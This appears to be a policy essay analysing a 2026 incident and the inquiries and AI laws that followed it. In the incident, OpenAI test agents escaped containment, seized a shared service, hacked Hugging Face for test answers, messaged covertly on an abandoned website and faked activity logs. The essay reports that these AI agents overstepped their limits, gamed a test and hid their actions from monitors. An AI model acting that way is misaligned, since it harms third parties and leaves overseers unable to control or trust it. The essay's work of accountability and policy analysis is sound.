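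According to the technical report that OpenAI published with the blog post, the first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared service. Nobody stopped the experiments. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a security test and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue.

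On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked out the shared service. After another alert the next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had identified. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

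A further alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI had ended all known work with that family of research models by 23 July, and it stopped training and running the main one on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found.

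### Where the two chronologies differ

Nguyen and colleagues built their chronology largely from OpenAI's disclosures, so they agree with the company on nearly every date, but they disagree about what it knew. OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Nguyen and colleagues leave this defence out of their chronology and label the signs in May "ignored" and the June alert "overridden".

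Those labels somewhat overstate the record, since staff did investigate the June alert before letting the test continue. But OpenAI's defence is weaker than it sounds, because its own responders had identified the message board eight days before 5 July. Either nobody told the leaders about this finding, or somebody did and they did not understand its importance. The company is accountable in both cases, though an investigator would question different people in each. The sixteen-event timeline in OpenAI's blog post omits the June alert.

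Nguyen and colleagues may also overstate how much staff could see in June. In discussing the June alert, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures come from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If that is right, most of that traffic came after the restart.

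The two accounts also measure the delay differently. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days, from 26 May to the final shutdown on 29 July, and don't mention that OpenAI halted the tests on 19 and 20 July. Counting to 20 July gives 55 days, which does little to excuse the delay.

OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post it changed the wording to "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a lapse.

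Both chronologies may be incomplete. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off access to the site. If they are right, the company had another warning before it resumed the tests.

### Three stories about one break-in

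In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) sorted the early reactions into three narratives. In the first, the break-in happened because OpenAI's models are so impressive. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". In the second, the models are impressive and therefore frightening. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk, renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. In the third, OpenAI was careless. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

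Klonick thinks the evidence supports the third narrative and that OpenAI told the first. OpenAI's apology also advertised its models by describing them as so capable that they had forced their way out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly said in KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

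Klonick wrote before OpenAI published its August report, which doesn't fit a single explanation. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, so her conclusion that "someone left the door open" understates their skill. But OpenAI's staff resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal service, and the agents' skill makes that decision look worse.

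Of the three narratives, admiration may protect a company most. Hugging Face had the clearest grounds for complaint, yet its chief executive publicly thanked the company responsible. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, but only before it knew who was behind the attack.

### What officials asked

Klonick also thought that politicians in Washington cared much more about passing laws than about what caused the break-in. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Her description became outdated two days after her article, when the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. The two lawmakers were concerned that the models had beaten OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed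 to notice in time.

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had released a model into the world "without reasonable controls or oversight". In the letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and asked it to preserve its records, including any complaints about safeguards.

A week later, 29 House members sent a letter with 23 questions about the incident and "any potential negligence" by OpenAI, including when the company could have halted the attack, who had warned it and whether anyone was monitoring the agents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August to determine whether OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

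These four requests came before the extinction warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that week. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", objected to redactions in its report and asked 16 questions.

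The table shows how these officials described the incident and the latest known step in each inquiry.

| Inquiry | Mentions existential risk? | Uses "rogue"? | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 31 July | No | Only in titles of articles it cites | Requested a briefing |
| Fifteen state attorneys general, 3 August | No | No | Demanded that OpenAI keep records and halt such tests |
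| 29 House members, 10 August | No | Yes | Rejected OpenAI's reply as insufficient, 2 September |
| Alabama attorney general, 24 August | No | Yes | Issued a subpoena |
| Senator Blumenthal, 9 September | No | Yes, eight times | Asked for answers by 24 September |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee, 9 September | Yes | Yes | Asked for answers by 1 October; inquiry still listed on 3 November |

All six describe lapses by OpenAI, and only Hawley's mentions existential risk. Blumenthal's letter is the best test of the complaint about "rogue". He used the word eight times, yet six of his seven questions were about what OpenAI knew, did or decided. He asked how the company had missed thousands of posts on public websites, whether it had limited the outside investigation, and when it had told the board's safety committee. For at least one senator, calling the agents rogue was a reason to question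 the company more closely.

Hawley's letter comes close to testing the critics' argument, because he knew of the extinction warnings when he wrote it. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he used the warnings to strengthen his case and asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* attributes the inquiry to the extinction warnings, while Solender and Curi attribute it to OpenAI's own report. Either way, the warnings did not stop him from asking about lapses.

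The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, gives the grounds as possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It dates the investigation's start to the summer, so the September warnings probably didn't cause it. The commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by 15 October (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). It has not said publicly which conduct it is examining.

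California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for binding commitments on security. The state has also filed the complaint that calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Nguyen and colleagues also list an investigation in Montana and Florida's request for a temporary injunction. None of these actions appears to have produced a finding or a penalty by early December 2026.

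News stories about the inquiries give the critics more support than the letters do. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) presented the senators' requests as a sign of growing concern about AI programs "eluding human control", although Blumenthal had mostly asked about the company's conduct. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentioned agents that hacked websites and a warning that a swarm of them could take over the internet, but no specific lapse that the commission might ask OpenAI to explain.

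By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's August report, led with the company's failure to act on those signs. The difference from the Associated Press' coverage may have more to do with timing than framing. Axios had a new report with detailed dates and decisions, while the Associated Press had a spokesperson who confirmed an investigation and declined to say more.

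### Questions without answers

OpenAI replied to the House members on 31 August, a week after their deadline. Two days later, Casar (2026), who had led the letter, complained that the company had not released the logs and had left many questions unanswered. These questions included how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether, as Reuters had reported, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Casar also still wanted to know how OpenAI had classified the models' danger before the test, and whether the safeguards its own policy required were in place.

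OpenAI's limits on the outside investigation left another gap. Casar wrote that METR and Redwood Research were allowed to study the period from 26 June to 13 July, a longer window than Fortune reported. Even that window excludes the warning signs in May and the shutdowns in late July.

Extinction talk is a poor explanation for these gaps. House members asked the questions, but in a letter rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI could leave parts of it unanswered with little consequence. People who fear catastrophe also noticed what was missing. In *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentator who thinks OpenAI is wrong to see its problem as mostly "prosaic" complains that the company's report contains no employees' reasoning. An investigator would need that reasoning to learn why staff let the test continue in June and resumed it in July.

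It is harder to tell what officials would have done without the break-in. States including New York and Colorado were already investigating OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, and Florida had sued it in June for allegedly marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. Hawley was pursuing chatbot companies over harm to children in 2025, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). If his staff or the states' lawyers set that work aside to study the break-in, one AI failure crowded out others, but nobody seems to have reported whether they did.

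### The Medicare breach

Another of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

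The late notice is an ordinary question of disclosure, and the prime minister's judgement did not depend on any view about extinction. The seriousness of the lapse depends on when OpenAI found out about the breach. Public distraction can't explain the delay, because nobody in Australia knew about the breach and so nobody could ask about it.

The response is more surprising. The breach did little damage, and by the time the government learned of it, extinction warnings and the Hugging Face inquiries were already competing for attention. If the crowding-out argument is right, such an incident would likely have been overlooked. The earlier break-in may instead have taught officials to take such cases seriously, although any government would probably object to an intrusion into its own health records.

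### How the five predictions fare

Prominent cases can't show how often crowding out happens. Suppose 40 smaller AI failures became public in the autumn of 2026, and officials followed up on 10 of them but would have followed up on 20 in a year without extinction warnings. Someone who studied those 10 would see officials asking careful questions, but no sign of the 10 inquiries that the warnings had displaced. The five predictions were also written after these events, so a good fit is weaker evidence than if someone had published them in June.

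The prediction that other AI harms lose their share of coverage remains untested, because testing it requires a count of articles. At least one present harm still received coverage. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, WIRED reported that people were using tools hosted on Hugging Face to make nude deepfakes. Two days later, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent Hugging Face a letter asking how it reviewed such tools before the public could use them. But Hugging Face was already in the news, so the break-in may have helped this story more than it hurt it. A report about deepfakes on a less famous website might have received less attention.

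The Quinnipiac poll at the end of September found widespread fear of AI and overwhelming support for independent safety standards. This is consistent with the prediction that worry about other harms does not fall, but it supports the prediction only weakly, because the poll had no question about operational lapses and did not compare the same people's answers before and after the break-in.

Some politicians and campaigners show signs of the predicted spread from one concern to another. Hawley raised extinction and then OpenAI's internal decisions in a single letter. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the break-in a "historic inflection point" and demanded binding standards for security and accountability. But people who write to Congress about AI are unusually interested in it and may have held both concerns long before July.

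The letters offer more evidence about blame, which was predicted to depend more on how independent the system sounded than on whether anyone mentioned extinction. Officials described the agents as escaping, colluding and going rogue, but still held OpenAI responsible. This suggests that how independent a system sounds has little effect on blame of the company, the part of the prediction that already had the weakest support. But the officials had lawyers, staff and detailed news reports, and someone who saw only a headline about rogue agents might have reached a different conclusion. The letters also can't be used to separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts.

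Finally, the known cases are evidence against the prediction that small incidents draw fewer official responses when they coincide with a large story. Besides the Australian response, Casar used his first letter to raise two unauthorised actions by agents during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Blumenthal asked in his letter about the posts on the German website. Officials might have ignored each of these incidents in a quieter summer. All of them involved agents acting without permission, so they strengthened the larger story instead of competing with it. The prediction could still hold for failures that don't resemble a break-in, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks its users' messages, which are the harms that critics in 2023 feared the public would forget.

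## Do catastrophe warnings lead lawmakers to the wrong remedies?

The state attorneys general who questioned OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in relied on existing consumer-protection laws. The fourth premise of the crowding-out argument is that lawmakers who write new laws with catastrophe in mind choose remedies that do little about ordinary lapses. Klonick made the fullest case for this premise eight days after OpenAI's announcement.

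OpenAI described the break-in as the work of models too powerful to contain. She argues that people who accept that description choose a kill switch, meaning a power to shut an AI system down. But in her view a kill switch would not fix what went wrong, because the company had turned off its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another firm to harm with no outside oversight. She also argues that a bad remedy is hard to replace once lawmakers have adopted it, as with the rules that led to cookie notices on websites.

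Klonick prefers four less dramatic remedies: mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal testing. People can support these without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

The third step is largely right about this incident. OpenAI's staff were able to take the agents' shared service offline on 5 July, and they chose to resume the tests two days later. A better shutdown switch would not have changed that choice. An outside official with the power to order a halt might have, but only if OpenAI had been required to report the problem. Shutdown powers and reporting duties therefore compete less than Klonick suggests, because officials need reports to know when to use those powers.

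### The AI Kill Switch Act

Klonick's main example was a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), fits her account of the framing. Lieu warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue", and the announcement used the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A director of ControlAI praised the bill and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

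Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible for the break-in. OpenAI's description of the break-in therefore can't have led the sponsors to choose a kill switch, though older warnings about runaway AI may have.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event would count:

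- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

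Klonick mentions the reporting duty in passing but doesn't credit the bill for it, although incident reporting is the first item on her list. The bill does much less about the other three items.

| Klonick's remedy | What the bill contains |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reports within 15 days, with nonpublic information exempt from open-records laws |
| Independent audits of testing and containment | Government checks, by audit or inspection, that a company obeyed an emergency order |
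| Liability to third parties | None, only civil penalties |
| Security standards for internal testing | None, only voluntary standards for shutting systems down |

The reporting duty also has a large gap, because an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which this no longer was once the agents reached the internet. Even so, the bill may leave out the incident its sponsors used to promote it.

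This supports Klonick's complaint that most AI rules don't apply to what companies do with models internally. It is weaker evidence against shutdown powers, because the exclusion would also undermine a law that only required reporting.

Congress has not settled on a kill switch either. In late November the kill-switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which in its original form would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lieu still wants audits despite his talk of rogue AI, and he is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

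An older counterexample is SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024 to address the risk of AI causing mass death or crippling infrastructure. According to Mission Local, it would have required a kill switch and annual third-party audits. Eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener's narrower bill the next year included neither requirement. Lawmakers worried about catastrophe had therefore sought a remedy on Klonick's list, which people who dismissed that worry helped to defeat.

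Newsom's stated reason was different. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The nudge experiments raised the same worry, that a remedy can seem to achieve more than it does.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Wiener's second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 shows how a law designed for catastrophes can leave out ordinary lapses.

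The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

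Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
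4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

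The law may not exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it expressly does. The exclusion covers tests designed to make models deceive their developer, and OpenAI designed its test to make them hack. Snow's comments also came about two weeks before outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The bigger obstacle is that the law requires an increase in catastrophic risk, so a state lawyer would have to show that agents trying to cheat on a test had materially raised the chance of 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

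This definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so many small failures can't add up to a catastrophe. If a company's agents caused 400 separate failures costing $3 million each, the total damage would be $1.2 billion, but none of the failures would meet the threshold.

Even a company that must report need not explain much. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, but it need not cover the cause. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. IAPS judged that the break-in probably also fell below the reporting thresholds in similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that none of the three laws would give policymakers much more than a summary.

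Lobbying explains the law's narrow definition of an incident better than catastrophic-risk framing does, even though the law's subject is catastrophic risk. Someone who fears a catastrophe has a strong reason to want reports of near misses, which may be the only warning before a disaster. Late amendments introduced the requirement of actual harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

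Klonick's last step, about remedies that are hard to replace, has more support here. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Yet the law's required annual review covers only which models and companies count as frontier, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers can still change that definition themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state after the break-in to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

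### Europe's two reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful models. High-risk systems include many that employers, schools and police forces use to make decisions about people. Under Article 73, providers of these systems must report serious incidents to a national authority.

Freshfields explains that an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One badly injured person is enough. A hiring tool that illegally rejects women could also cause a serious incident, although it could never cause a critical safety incident under SB 53.

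Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025. The office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 73's duty for high-risk systems can have little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin (2026), postponed those rules. DLA Piper gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for many stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

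The EU delayed its rules on biased hiring tools and kept those on the most powerful models on schedule, which looks like what the critics predicted. But Lewis Silkin describes the Omnibus, the package containing the delay, as an attempt to reduce the burden of regulation and deal with problems in applying it, and doesn't mention a shift of concern towards catastrophe. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Hanna and Bender had included deepfake pornography among the harms they said were obscured by talk of extinction.

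The AI Act's rule for powerful models, the part of the Act closest to a catastrophe law, also required OpenAI to report an operational lapse in which nobody seems to have been hurt. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the incident, in which OpenAI's agents used an abandoned website to exchange messages. SB 53 did not cover it. OpenAI may not have reported the incident quickly, because it happened in the spring and the European Commission would not say when the company filed its report.

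### One failure under each law

Suppose the supplier that deleted the hospital's four thousand bookings trained its own model, is large enough for all these laws to apply, and sells its agent in California and Europe. The deletion costs the hospital $3 million. The table shows what the supplier would have to report if nobody was hurt, if one patient became seriously ill after missing an appointment, and if the same thing happened in ordinary use instead of in a test.

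| Law | In a test, nobody hurt | In a test, one patient seriously ill | In ordinary use, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passes it | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Report to Homeland Security within 15 days if the agent pursued an unintended goal |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if this counts as loss of control | Nothing |
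| EU duty for high-risk systems | Nothing, as a booking agent is probably not high-risk | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, for the same reason |
| EU duty for the most powerful models | Probably nothing | Report to the AI Office without undue delay | Probably nothing |

The supplier's lapses, from the live password to the six-day delay, are the same in both versions of the test. Under SB 53 and the EU's rule for powerful models, the supplier must report them only if a patient happens to become ill. A threshold of one injury has the same problem as a threshold of 50, though it exempts fewer lapses from reporting.

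The last column is a problem for Klonick's argument. The bill's sponsors promoted it with talk of rogue AI, but it would cover a near miss outside testing that the laws already in force would probably not cover, because three of the bill's four categories require no damage.

Older laws would fill some of the gaps. If the hospital were in Europe, data-protection law would normally require it to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning that patients' records had been destroyed, and require the supplier to tell the hospital without undue delay. A wait of six days would be hard to defend. SB 53 leaves such duties in place.

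SB 53 also requires large companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released a coding model. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards at issue were necessary only for models that could also operate independently over long periods. A law about catastrophe thus led to a dispute over whether a company had followed its own procedures.

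The law's protection for whistleblowers is useful but narrow. Staff can warn the attorney general or federal authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at the hospital's supplier who saw a colleague dismiss the alert might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations.

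### When both kinds of law advance together

California passed a catastrophe law, SB 53, without neglecting ordinary harms, which is evidence against the idea that catastrophe warnings lead lawmakers away from those harms. The state enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the session that produced SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI backed four more California bills, covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

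Few of the AI bills that state lawmakers propose are about catastrophe. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025. About a dozen were AI safety bills like SB 53, while 33 offered broad consumer protection and 320 dealt with deepfakes. But a critic could reasonably say that the catastrophe bill had more success than the broader ones, since California enacted SB 53 that year, while the consumer-protection bills failed to gain traction and Colorado delayed the law that had inspired them.

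These figures, like counts of newspaper stories, can't show what lawmakers would have done without the catastrophe bills. Committees might have had time to pass more laws on present harms, or they might have passed fewer because fewer members cared about AI. The figures rule out only the extreme claim that lawmakers who worry about catastrophe stop dealing with anything else.

The history of a single bill can be more revealing, because amendments are dated and lobbyists often say what they want. The records of SB 1047 and SB 53 suggest that industry opposition and the governor's veto did more than fear of extinction to remove audits and narrow incident reporting. Nobody seems to have identified a bill on present harms that failed because a catastrophe bill took its place, though legislative records wouldn't show bills that no one had time to write.

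Extinction warnings are also being used as evidence against the companies whose leaders gave them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with Lennard's view that such talk is "highly convenient" for the industry.

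The plaintiffs are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which is closer to the remedy Klonick feared and at least as blunt as a kill switch. A judge could grant that without finding out who at OpenAI decided to resume the tests on 7 July. The documents the two sides exchange before a trial might reveal this, if the case gets that far.
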